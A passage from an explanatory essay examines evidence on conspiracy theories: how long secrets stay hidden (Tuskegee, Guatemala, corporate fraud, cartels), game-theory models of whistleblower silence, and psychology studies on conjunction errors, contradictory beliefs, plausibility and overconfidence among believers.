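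The public may also have good reason to reject a leak. William Thompson, a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said that he and his colleagues had withheld findings from a study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Hagen presents this as an insider's leak that was not accepted, though he adds that another of Thompson's statements could describe an ordinary scientific disagreement. Even if the complaint was fair, it concerned one study and would not invalidate the separate studies from other countries.

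### The secrets that nobody has found

Hagen and David Coady argue that nobody can calculate what share of conspiracies come out, because the total number is unknown. Coady adds that no one can give an example of a secret that people are still keeping, however many there are.

Studying only exposed plots can badly distort an estimate of how long secrets last. Suppose 100 plots all began 20 years ago. Half are leaky, with a 20% chance of exposure each year, and half are tight, with a 0.5% chance. By now, about 49 of the leaky plots and five of the tight ones will have come out. A researcher who studied those 54 would find that they lasted a little over five years on average, and might conclude that plots rarely last long. Yet 46 plots would still be secret, and all 100 would last an average of about 100 years before exposure.

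From 1946 to 1948, Public Health Service researchers deliberately infected people in Guatemala with syphilis and other sexually transmitted diseases. The subjects included prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients, and *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* puts their number at about 1,500. The lead investigator was John Cutler, who later berated Buxtun at the Atlanta meeting. The researchers never published the experiments. According to *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research*, Reverby uncovered the full story from records in Cutler's archives in 2010, 62 years after the experiments ended.

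If Reverby had not looked through those papers, the Guatemala experiments would still be missing from any list of exposed conspiracies. A whistleblower exposed the same agency's Tuskegee study, which its researchers did publish. A sample of whistleblower cases would therefore include Tuskegee but not Guatemala, making secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

Coady also argues that an exposed conspiracy has not necessarily failed, because many plotters need secrecy only for a while. The Tuskegee researchers had collected 40 years of data by the time their study was exposed in 1972. Coady's argument is a good reply to the claim that conspiracies never achieve anything, but it does not help someone who believes an old theory. A moon landing hoax would have had to stay secret for more than half a century, and Hagen accepts that exposure is the kind of failure that matters in that case.

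The missing cases don't show that hidden plots are common, either. We can't tell what share of plots stay hidden without a way to count those that would normally have stayed hidden.

### Estimates from corporate fraud and price-fixing

The auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators looked at those clients with unusual suspicion. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this episode to compare how much existing fraud came to light at these companies and at similar companies that had used other auditors.

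Suppose extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny must miss at least two frauds in three. The share may be higher, because even extra scrutiny won't expose every fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They concluded that about 10% of large American public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 14%.

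If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the method overstates how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. A corporate fraud may also need only a few people in a finance department, so the estimate is a poor guide to plots with thousands of members. But it shows that a secret shared by a few people can often survive routine checks by professionals whose job is to find it.

Other economists have studied price-fixing cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree on what to charge. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used how long cartels had lasted before the US authorities caught them to estimate that the chance of detection was at most 13 to 17% a year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) applied the same method to cartels punished by the European Commission and got about 13%. At 15% a year, half of all cartels would be detected within four to five years, and only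 4% would stay undetected for 20.

These figures are upper limits because they come only from cartels that got caught. The true rate for all cartels, including those never discovered, must be lower.

Cartel detection rates are far higher than the usual leak rates. If ten managers typically knew about a cartel, a detection rate of 15% a year would come to about 1.6% per manager, roughly 4,000 times Grimes's lowest rate. Part of the difference is that customers and investigators detect cartels too. Competition authorities also offer leniency to a member who confesses, which gives each firm a reason to confess before the others do. Few members of the plots in famous conspiracy theories could expect leniency for confessing.

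### Why people stay silent and plotters stay few

Many people may know about wrongdoing without any of them being willing to confirm it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) uses game theory to explain how this could happen in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, one employee reports a problem to management, and colleagues who privately believe the report have to decide whether to back it. Giving evidence invites scrutiny of their own conduct, which they can avoid by staying silent.

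The management will investigate only if a share s of the colleagues support the report. In Ercole's model, a colleague who is just on the point of speaking up has no idea how many others will, and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. The chance of getting enough support is then 1 − s. Let θ be how serious the problem is, B the benefit of having backed a successful report (per unit of seriousness), and c the cost of giving evidence. If the management rejects the report, a supporter ends up worse off than a silent colleague by an amount D. Speaking and staying silent are equally attractive when

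(1 − s) × (Bθ − c) = s × D

so a colleague speaks up only if the problem is at least as serious as

θ* = [c + D × s / (1 − s)] / B

Suppose that B is 1 and that c and D are both 3. If management needs support from a quarter of the colleagues, the colleagues will speak up about any problem with a seriousness of 4 or more. If it needs support from three quarters, the threshold rises to 12, so they would stay silent about a problem rated 8 even if they all knew about it.

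This formula does not include legal protection for the person who makes the report. Such protection can therefore lead to more reports without making management act on any more of them. Retaliation is also common. The American Scholar reports that in a 2010 study of 216 corporate frauds, more than 82% of the named employees who had reported the fraud lost their jobs or were punished in some other way. When Buxtun showed his boss his first report on Tuskegee, the boss asked Buxtun to forget his name, because he had a family and wanted to keep his job.

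Ercole did not estimate the model's numbers from data. Fear also can't explain every case of silence. The model describes colleagues who believe that a report is true and serious, but most of Buxtun's colleagues saw no problem with the study.

Ercole also considers people who actively plot against a whistleblower. Suppose that a plot needs some minimum number of members, and that any more would add to the risk without making success more likely. If each of m members has a probability r of later revealing the plot, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − r)^m. With a gain of G from an undiscovered plot and a loss of L from exposure, each member can expect

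(1 − r)^m × G − [1 − (1 − r)^m] × L

With G at 10, L at 50 and r at 2%, a plot of four people is worth 5.3 to each member. A plot of nine is worth almost nothing, and in a plot of 20 each member can expect to lose 9.9. Rational plotters therefore recruit as few people as they can. Ercole's example is the Countess of Chester Hospital, where an employment tribunal found in 2025 that the chairman and three directors had conspired to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns about the board's conduct.

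Both sides can use this model. Hagen can cite the silent colleagues as a reason to doubt that somebody would have talked, and the small plots fit his suggestion that a moon hoax would have involved far fewer people than all of NASA. But sensible plotters will probably not attempt a job that needs hundreds of accomplices, which is a reason to give theories about very large plots a low prior probability, even if such a plot might have stayed secret once it began.

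### Data that could settle the question

To measure how long secrets last, researchers would need a list of secret operations compiled without regard to whether they had come out. An intelligence agency's archives might provide one. If the agency released all its files on operations that began in the 1950s, historians could record how many people knew the purpose of each operation, whether those people thought it was wrong, when someone first leaked it and when the public accepted the leak. If an operation was still secret when the files were released, historians would record that it had stayed secret at least until then.

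Suppose the files described 200 operations, each known to 100 people, and 60 of the operations had come out within 30 years. The leak rate would then be about 120 leaks per million people per year. Researchers could calculate separate rates for operations that the participants were proud of and those that disgusted them.

The archives would have gaps, since officials burn files and criminals often keep none. For corporate fraud, regulators could choose companies at random and examine them as closely as they examine suspected ones. They could then measure how much fraud ordinary checks miss without assuming anything about Arthur Andersen's clients. But neither approach would find many secrets shared by hundreds of thousands of people, so any estimate for a plot that large would still have to rely on much smaller plots.

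## Whether believers misjudge combined and complex claims

Each claim that believers add to a conspiracy theory gives it another way to be false. If they tend to overlook this, they should also overestimate how likely combinations of claims are when the claims are unrelated to the theories they accept. Psychologists have tested this prediction with puzzles modelled on the Linda problem, the best-known demonstration of the conjunction error.

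### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

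Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda matches their idea of each group. She doesn't sound much like a bank teller, and adding feminism improves the match.

The students may also have confused a likelihood with a posterior probability. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 female bank tellers are feminists, and that Linda's description fits 40 of them and 45 of the other 900. The description then fits 40% of the feminist tellers but only 8.5% of all tellers, so it is far more probable if Linda is a feminist bank teller than if she is any bank teller. Yet only 40 of the 85 tellers it fits are feminists. People who judge a conspiracy theory only by how well it explains the evidence make the same mistake.

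Tversky and Kahneman point out that this can't explain every error. In October 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, would reach the next year's final. 72% thought Borg more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The question gave no description, so they couldn't have judged a description's likelihood by mistake.

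Training in statistics makes the conjunction error less common, at least on the Linda problem. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. But doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms made it 91% of the time.

Some researchers doubt that these answers are errors. In everyday language, "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and it is a more credible story that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, add that someone who describes Linda at length presumably wants listeners to use the description, which is irrelevant if the question is about mathematical probability. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain it to an imaginary foreigner who didn't know the word "probability". Fifteen of the 18 had made the error,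 and 12 of those 15 never explained the word in a mathematical sense. The most common substitute was "possibility".

In another of their studies, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description. This reduced the error rate from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none made the error. Other researchers have had less success with such questions, and in one earlier study 81% of answers were still wrong.

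Language can't be the whole explanation, because people also make the error when nobody mentions probability. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't come up unless the shorter one does too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

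A wrong answer to one of these puzzles may come from poor reasoning or from a different interpretation of the question. If conspiracy believers give more wrong answers, they may simply be more likely to take "probable" to mean "plausible". Asking for numbers reduces this problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that people make the Linda error about 30 percentage points less often when they estimate probabilities than when they rank the statements.

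### Conspiracist ideation and conjunction errors

In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, Brotherton and French (2014) gave 91 members of the public in London 24 short stories, of which eight were ordinary, eight hinted at the paranormal and eight hinted at conspiracy. In one story, Patrick works for a drug company and discovers that one of its popular medicines increases the risk of heart disease. Participants estimated the chances in 100 that a computer failure destroyed his data, that he lost his place on the project, and that both things happened. Anyone who rated both events together as more likely than either one alone made a conjunction error.

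A reader who distrusts drug companies can reasonably give a high probability to the data loss and the removal both happening, but not a higher one than to either event alone. Suppose that without a cover-up the data loss has a probability of 2% and the removal 10%, that with a cover-up the probabilities are 50% and 80%, and that the two events are independent in each case. A reader who thinks a cover-up 10% likely should then put the combination at 4%, and one who thinks it 50% likely should put it at 20%. The second reader should also put the data loss at 26% and the removal at 45%, both higher than the combination.

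Brotherton and French measured conspiracist ideation by asking about well-known theories, such as those about Princess Diana, 9/11 and the moon landings. They then ran a second study with 95 psychology students and a questionnaire that didn't mention particular events. The correlation, r, is 0 if two measures are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
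| r between conspiracist ideation and all errors | .37 | .29 |
| r with errors in ordinary stories | .36 | .21 |
| r with errors in conspiracy stories | .36 | .30 |
| r with errors in paranormal stories | .24 | not tested |
| Average errors, more believing half | 9.7 of 24 | 8.6 of 16 |
| Average errors, less believing half | 6.6 of 24 | 6.8 of 16 |

The link with ordinary stories matters most, because belief in conspiracies can't influence the answers there. It suggests that people who accept more conspiracy theories are somewhat worse at judging combined claims, whatever the subject.

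The difference is modest, though. If the error counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the more believing half would make more errors than one from the other half about 65% of the time in the first study and 63% in the second, compared with 50% if there were no link. The samples were also small, so the true correlation could plausibly be from .18 to .54 in the first study and from .09 to .46 in the second. The less believing half also made many errors.

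The people Brotherton and French call believers were hardly committed. In the first study they averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the sceptical side of the midpoint. The score also included whether people found each theory interesting and worth considering, and someone can find a theory interesting without believing it.

Careless answers could have produced part of the link in the first study. Someone who writes down three numbers at random will make a conjunction error two times in three, or 16 times in 24 stories. If the same person also answered the questionnaire at random, they would score about 4, higher than most of this sceptical sample. A few such people would make conspiracist ideation and errors appear to rise together. This is much less of a worry in the second study, where the typical score was at the midpoint of the scale.

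Brotherton and French suspect believers are less willing to accept coincidences. Film of the Kennedy assassination shows a man opening an umbrella just before the shots, and some theorists think he was signalling to the gunmen. Someone who sees connections like this may find two events together more plausible than either alone. But Brotherton and French acknowledge that accepting conspiracy theories may instead teach people to look for hidden connections, or that each may encourage the other.

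Wabnegger, Gremsl and Schienle (2021) found a different pattern in *The association between the belief in coronavirus conspiracy theories, miracles...*. Their 500 participants, mostly university students, judged the probability of statements in 18 scenarios about coronavirus conspiracies, miraculous healings or everyday matters. People more inclined to conspiracist thinking made more errors in the coronavirus scenarios, and more religious people made more errors in those about miracles. Neither conspiracist thinking nor religiosity was significantly linked to errors in the everyday scenarios.

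If that pattern is right, believers are less critical of combined claims that fit what they already think, as religious people are with miracles, but have no general weakness with combined claims. However, finding a significant link in one set of scenarios and a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the two links differ. Wabnegger and colleagues also mention that their participants were fairly sceptical and made few errors, which would have made a general link harder to detect.

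The wording of the scenarios may also have contributed. Ellwood (2021), in *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a 'conjunction fallacy'*, quotes one pair of statements. The first was that the Bill Gates Foundation strives for a high vaccination rate, and the second was that it does so "and thus wants to increase its wealth". The words "and thus" turn the second statement into an explanation of the first. Someone who suspects Gates might rate it highly for being a good explanation, without comparing the two probabilities. Even "and" alone can be ambiguous, and Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) examine this ambiguity in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*.

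Gagliardi's (2023) review of research on cognitive biases reports that several studies have found conspiracy believers more prone to such errors. However, *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* observes that most research on conspiracy beliefs concerns implausible theories. These results may therefore not apply to people who suspected Nixon in 1972.

A person can avoid conjunction errors and still hold unreasonable beliefs. For example, someone who is 95% sure that NASA faked the moon landing, and 90% sure that it did so with Stanley Kubrick's help, has obeyed the conjunction rule.

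### Does complexity make a theory more convincing?

Complexity might even attract people to a conspiracy theory, if a complicated plot makes a better story. Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg (2022), in *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, gave 192 people explanations of ten subjects, including Princess Diana's death, the moon landings and Bigfoot. Each person read a conspiracy theory about five of the subjects and a factual account of the other five, all taken from public websites. They rated from 0 to 100 how complex and how believable each explanation was.

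The conspiracy theories on those websites may simply have had more parts. For a second experiment with 200 people, the researchers therefore wrote their own explanations in matched pairs. In one conspiracy version, the Soviet government paid Hollywood producers to air the cartoon *The Jetsons* as propaganda. In the factual version, the American government paid them to air it to raise people's spirits. The two versions had the same number of steps, but participants still rated the conspiracy theories as more complex:

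| | Experiment 1, conspiracy | Experiment 1, factual | Experiment 2, conspiracy | Experiment 2, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average complexity | 45.7 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| Average believability | 36.0 | 70.3 | 14.7 | 77.9 |
| r between the two ratings | .45 | −.13 | .35 | −.13 |

Marsh and colleagues suggest that secrecy makes people imagine further hidden parts. If so, readers of a conspiracy theory sense that it depends on unstated parts, which is also what its critics say.

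The correlations are harder to interpret. Marsh and colleagues conclude that participants found more complex conspiracy theories more believable, because ratings of complexity and believability were positively correlated. But they calculated this correlation from each participant's average ratings, so it shows that people who generally rated conspiracy theories as more complex also tended to find them more believable. It doesn't show that anyone believed a complex theory more than a simple one.

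The two can even go in opposite directions. Suppose that two readers each rate a simple theory and an elaborate one:

| | Simple theory: complexity, belief | Elaborate theory: complexity, belief | Averages: complexity, belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious reader | 60, 50 | 80, 40 | 70, 45 |
| Dismissive reader | 10, 10 | 30, 0 | 20, 5 |

Both readers find the elaborate theory less believable. But the curious reader gives higher average ratings for both complexity and belief, so across readers the two ratings rise together. Real participants may have rated theories this way, since someone who thinks a theory is stupid may give it a low score on every scale. Few people would dismiss the factual accounts that way, which could explain why complexity and belief weren't linked for those accounts.

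"Complex" is also ambiguous. When Marsh and colleagues asked what made an explanation complex, some participants mentioned the number of parts, but others mentioned difficult language or the quality of the logic. Only the number of parts is close to what the chain rule covers.

### How much a theory seems to explain

Believers might accept a theory's extra claims because they think the theory explains more with them. Keeley argued that conspiracy theories do explain more than their rivals, since they also cover errant data. Marsh and Kleinberg (2025), in *Go Big or Go Hoax*, tested whether people think conspiracy theories explain more. They chose 40 little-known topics, such as the rumour that the singer Avril Lavigne died and a look-alike replaced her. About half of the 400 American participants read 20 conspiracy theories each, and the rest read 20 factual accounts each.

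Participants thought the conspiracy theories explained less than the factual accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the conspiracy theories 32 and the factual accounts 45 for how much they explained, and 35 and 56 for how well new discoveries would fit in. Participants were rating short summaries that usually left out the unexplained details believers collect, so Keeley may still be right about people who have spent weeks reading about a theory.

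Participants who thought that the conspiracy theories explained more also found them much more believable, with a correlation of .79. The correlation between belief and fitting new discoveries was .75. For factual accounts the figures were lower, at .51 and .62. (Like the correlations for complexity, these compare participants, not theories.)

Marsh and Kleinberg leave open whether people believe a theory because they think it has broad scope, or think it has broad scope because they believe it. Belief probably explains much of the link for new discoveries, because anyone who thinks an account is true should expect later findings to agree with it. A high rating could also mean that the theory is too vague for any discovery to contradict it, but responses to the question can't show which reason applies.

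### Testing the effect of one added claim

To test whether details persuade people, researchers need to add one and measure how belief changes. PsyPost describes five experiments, with 2,254 people, in which Marko Kovic and Tobias Füchslin used a similar design to study the influence of an event's probability instead. In two of them, participants read that a famous journalist had died suddenly of a heart attack. Different versions of the story quoted a doctor who put the chance of a heart attack at figures from 95% to 1%. The lower the figure, the more readers suspected murder.

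PsyPost attributes this to a cognitive bias, but Bayes' rule also requires a shift in that direction. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would murder the journalist and make it look like a heart attack. The odds of murder against natural death are then about 1 to 950 if the journalist had a 95% chance of a heart attack, and 1 to 10 if the chance was 1%. Readers may still have overreacted, but researchers could show that only by comparing the size of the shift with the size Bayes' rule requires.

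A similar experiment could test added claims. Participants would read about a fire that destroys a government archive. One group reads a claim that an official arranged the fire, and another reads a claim that an official arranged it to destroy evidence of bribery. Each group estimates in how many of 100 such cases the whole claim would be true. A third group assumes that an official arranged the fire and estimates the chance that the motive was to destroy evidence of bribery. If the first group's average is 20% and the third group's is 50%, the second group's should be about 10%, which is half of 20%.

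An average of 25% in the second group would be an outright conjunction error. An average of 15% would obey the conjunction rule but still underestimate how much the added claim lowers the probability, a mistake that puzzles like the Linda problem can't detect. Other groups would read equally detailed accounts of an accidental fire. If believers have a general weakness, they should underestimate this effect more than other people in both kinds of account. If their weakness is limited to conspiracies, the difference should appear only in the accounts of arson.

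Participants would also need to know that investigators had listed these accounts as possibilities before collecting any evidence. Otherwise they could reasonably take a specific motive as a sign that the writer knew something, and so trust the longer account more.

The experiment would have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point effect of the added claim 80% of the time would take about 800 people. Detecting a 5-point difference in that effect between the half of the sample that believes more and the half that believes less would take about 3,100. Brotherton and French had 186 people across both studies.

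Even a clear result wouldn't show that conjunction errors cause anyone to believe real conspiracy theories. To test this, researchers could teach the conjunction rule to a random half of a new group, give the others an unrelated lesson, and ask everyone about real theories a month later. If people believe partly because they overlook that each added claim makes a theory less likely, the lesson should weaken belief in elaborate theories more than belief in simple claims, such as that Oswald did not act alone. If people get better at the puzzles but believe the same theories as before, their errors probably did not sustain those beliefs.

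The effect may be small. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, an analysis by Stasielowicz found that examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers works better than promoting scepticism in general. A lesson that applied the chain rule to a theory the participants believed might therefore work better than one that used the Linda problem.

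## Whether believers contradict themselves or ignore evidence

Teaching probability can't change the mind of a believer who explains away all the evidence against a conspiracy theory. Some psychologists think such believers are common. In 1994 Goertzel described conspiracy belief as a "monological belief system", a closed network of theories that support one another. People who accept one conspiracy theory do tend to accept others, even about unrelated events.

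Theories that contradict each other can't support each other in this way, so people who accept one should be more inclined to reject the other. But *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reported the opposite.

### Contradictory theories about Diana and bin Laden

Wood and colleagues asked 137 British psychology students to rate their agreement with various conspiracy theories from 1 to 7. In one, Princess Diana faked her death so that she and her companion, Dodi Fayed, could live in seclusion. In another, business enemies of the Fayed family had the couple killed. Students who agreed more with the first theory also tended to agree more with the second (r = .25). Those who suspected murder mostly disagreed that the death was an accident, so the students weren't simply giving similar answers to every question.

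In a second study, 102 students gave their views on Osama bin Laden within six weeks of the American raid that killed him in Pakistan in May 2011. The more likely they thought it was that he was already dead before the raid, the more likely they tended to think it was that he was still alive (r = .21). Wood and colleagues also asked whether the US government seemed to be hiding something about the raid, and the link between the two theories almost disappeared once they controlled for the answers. They concluded that both theories appeal to people who think the authorities are lying, and that believing bin Laden was alive was "apparently no obstacle" to believing he had been dead for years.

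But these correlations could appear even if nobody contradicted themselves. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure of the official account and gives each of two rival theories 5%, while Sam is only 40% sure of it and gives each rival 30%. Sam rates both theories higher than Ruth does, so in a sample of people like them the two ratings would be correlated, even though each person's probabilities add up to 100%. Evidence of a cover-up can also raise the probability of several incompatible stories at once.

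Few of the students were committed believers, either. Their average agreement that Diana faked her death was 1.5 out of 7. In the bin Laden study, they gave the official account an average of 5.0 out of 6 and each of the two conspiracy theories about 3.1. Those scores combined agreement with ratings of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each claim was. Wood and colleagues left out a rating of how interesting each claim was, because people can find two rival theories equally interesting without contradicting themselves. People can also find both worth considering without contradiction, but the scores included that rating.

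Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, complains that Sutton and Douglas later recognised problems with Goertzel's idea but not with their own study. He also quotes a description of conspiracy beliefs as "monological in nature" from a review co-written by the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen. Van Prooijen later led a much larger study of contradictory beliefs, and its results undermined the usual reading of the 2012 result.

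### How sceptics can produce the correlation

Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, noticed that people who reject both theories also make the two ratings go together. These ten invented people rate two theories about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Accepts that it was an accident | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|---|
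| Six sceptics, each | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Beth | No | 5 | 2 |
| Carl | No | 4 | 2 |
| Dina | No | 2 | 4 |
| Evan | No | 2 | 5 |

Across all ten people, the correlation is .31, about what Wood and colleagues found, even though nobody agrees with both theories. Among the four who reject the official account, the correlation is −.93, because each favours one theory over the other. The overall correlation is positive only because the other six give both theories the lowest rating.

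To see whether this happens with real answers, van Prooijen and colleagues ran four studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Participants rated 28 pairs of contradictory theories and also said whether they believed the official account of each event. Combining the studies gave these correlations:

| Participants | Average correlation between contradictory theories |
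|---|---|
| Everyone | .40 |
| Those who accepted the official account | .43 |
| Those who rejected it | −.13 |
| Those who rejected it, where one theory had the person dead and the other had them alive | −.25 |

The correlation reported in 2012 holds up, but it comes mostly from people who believe neither theory. In the fourth study, 206 people rejected the official account of Diana's death. On average, they rated the theory that the government killed her at 3.7 out of 5 and the theory that she faked her death at 1.6.

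There were exceptions. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, those who agreed more strongly that the climate isn't changing also tended to agree more strongly that it is changing naturally (r = .33). This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since someone may doubt that the climate is changing but think any change would be natural.

Studying only people who reject the official account, though, can make two beliefs look more opposed than they are. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 believe Diana was murdered and 20 believe she faked her death, with four people in both groups. Suppose also that these 36 believers all reject the official account and everyone else accepts it. Among all 100 people, the two beliefs are uncorrelated. Among the 36, the correlation is −.80, even though four of them contradict themselves.

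A better way to find out how many people hold contradictory beliefs is to count them. Van Prooijen and colleagues report that only a small proportion of their participants agreed with both theories in a contradictory pair. A few people do seem to contradict themselves, but it is wrong to describe this as typical of conspiracy believers.

### Conviction or plausibility

Even someone who agrees with two incompatible theories may only mean that either could be true. The philosopher Lee Basham has accused psychologists of mistaking "strong suspicions" for "settled beliefs". *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?* (Nera and Sutton, 2025) reports three studies that tested whether people who agree with a conspiracy theory believe it or only suspect it.

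In the first, 582 Americans rated their agreement with ten well-known theories. To include more believers, Nera and Sutton recruited half the sample from people who had refused a COVID-19 vaccine. For each theory, participants then chose whether the available evidence definitely proves it true, definitely proves it false, or they did not know. The table gives the results for four of the theories and for all ten together:

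| Theory | "Completely agree" and say it is proven true | "Completely disagree" and say it is proven false |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities hide the harm done by vaccines | 88% | 87% |
| A secret New World Order plans to rule | 81% | 61% |
| NASA staged the moon landings | 72% | 83% |
| Corporations withhold scientific breakthroughs | 66% | 76% |
| All ten | 74% | 79% |

About three quarters of the "completely agree" answers therefore seem to express conviction. That share may be slightly too high, because someone who was 95% sure had to choose between "definitely proves" and "I do not know". The people who completely disagreed were on the whole just as certain, sometimes with less reason, since it is hard to see what evidence could definitely prove, for example, that no secret group plans to rule the world.

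The second study, of 790 Americans, included three theories that Nera and Sutton had made up. One was that Red Bull contains hidden ingredients that sap people's energy over time, so that they keep buying it. Agreement with the existing theories was strongly correlated with agreement with the invented ones (r = .73). Nobody could have seen evidence for the invented theories, and most participants said they knew nothing about them, so much of this agreement must have come from general suspicion. However, people who agreed with an invented theory were more likely to claim to know something about it.

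In the third study, 495 French speakers rated the ten real theories for agreement, truth and plausibility. Agreement correlated at .93 with truth and .82 with plausibility. Nera and Sutton conclude that agreement mainly expresses conviction, but that the usual questionnaires largely mix conviction with plausibility. They add that answering the same questions three times in a row may have inflated the correlations.

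These results weaken Basham's objection for people who choose the strongest answer. They give much less support to the claim about contradictory beliefs, because few participants in those studies strongly agreed with either theory, let alone both. In the first study, people who said they completely agreed also mostly appealed to the evidence. If Napolitano is right that evidence cannot support a self-insulated belief, these believers either hold a different kind of belief or are wrong about why they hold it.

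### Plausible theories and poor reasoning

The link between conspiracist ideation and conjunction errors suggests that believers reason worse than other people. Many other studies have linked belief in conspiracy theories to poorer cognitive skills. But Imhoff and Bertlich argue in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* that these studies may show only that people who reason badly accept more false claims of any kind, because the questionnaires mostly ask about false or far-fetched theories.

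Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024) had tested the idea in *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory*. They invented conspiracy theories, asked 122 German students how plausible each one was, and kept the three most plausible and three implausible ones. Dolan (2024), in *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories*, gives an example of each kind. In the plausible one, a media owner and an investment banker secretly manipulate share prices. In the implausible one, the government of a country called Lumaria stages a terrorist attack before an election.

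Next, 271 people in Britain and the United States rated all six theories. They also took a test of whether they could resist an obvious but wrong answer, and another of whether they mistook impressive-sounding nonsense for wisdom. People who did worse on these tests found the implausible theories more convincing. Test scores were not significantly linked to how convincing people found the plausible theories.

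The students' opinions are an imperfect guide to plausibility. Governments have staged attacks, as Nazi Germany did at a radio station in Gleiwitz in 1939 to justify invading Poland. A second study, with 292 people, avoided this problem by changing the evidence instead of the theory. Participants read about an invented event and several possible explanations, including a conspiracy, and then received information that supported either the conspiracy or another explanation. Again, people with weaker cognitive skills were more inclined than others to accept the conspiracy, but only when the evidence was against it.

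So poor reasoning seems to be linked to accepting badly supported conspiracy theories, not conspiracy theories in general. This fits particularism well, because it suggests that someone can be open to conspiracy theories and still tell good ones from bad. It doesn't support belief in a faked moon landing, which is one of the implausible theories.

Conspiracist ideation was linked to belief in both kinds of theory, but more strongly to belief in the implausible ones. In the second study, this remained true after participants read information discrediting the conspiracy. Frenken and colleagues suggest that suspicious people give too little weight to such information.

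Suspicious readers can remain more confident in a conspiracy than trusting readers even when both give the evidence the same weight. Suppose one reader begins with a probability of 50% for the conspiracy and another with 20%, and both then learn something four times as probable if there was no conspiracy. By Bayes' rule, the first should fall to 20% and the second to about 6%. The first reader is still more than three times as confident, but both readers' odds have fallen by a factor of four. To show that suspicious readers underweight evidence, researchers have to compare how much each reader's odds change, not just how confident each reader ends up.

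Imhoff and Bertlich give another example of how far-fetched theories can distort research. They found that people who accepted more conspiracy theories were less likely to support democratic principles, but this link disappeared when they controlled for belief in implausible claims unrelated to conspiracies. They also predict that the link between belief in conspiracy theories and poor reasoning will weaken, or even reverse, in very corrupt countries, where suspicion is more often correct.

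### Overconfidence

People may hold on to a weak theory because they trust their own judgement too much. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025), in *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, tested this in eight studies with 4,181 American adults. Participants took tests of numeracy or perception, then estimated their scores. The more they overestimated their scores, the more conspiracy theories they tended to believe, even after the researchers controlled for actual scores, analytic thinking and narcissism.

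Someone who scores badly has more room to overestimate, so low ability can look like overconfidence on a numeracy test. One of the perception tests largely avoided this problem by asking participants to identify images so obscure that they could do little more than guess (Dolan, 2025, *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*). Those who thought they had done well were therefore overconfident rather than unskilled, and they too believed more conspiracy theories.

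Overconfidence was most strongly linked to belief in the most unusual theories. It was not linked to belief in conspiracies that historians have verified, such as the government's surveillance of civil rights leaders. Like the results on cognitive skill, this suggests a problem with believing unsupported theories rather than conspiracy theories in general.

Believers also overestimated how many people agreed with them. They thought they were in the majority 93% of the time, but a majority of participants accepted the conspiratorial claims only 12% of the time. Even people who thought scientists were hiding the truth about a flat Earth expected most others to agree.

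Overestimating how many people agree with them could help believers keep a theory without making excuses for it. If most people had independently looked into a theory and accepted it, that would be some evidence for it, so a believer who wrongly thinks this has happened will be too confident. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the believers how few people agree with them, then asking all of them about the theory again. Without such a test, we can't tell whether overconfidence leads people to conspiracy theories or whether feeling that they have uncovered a secret makes them overconfident.

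### How often people change their minds

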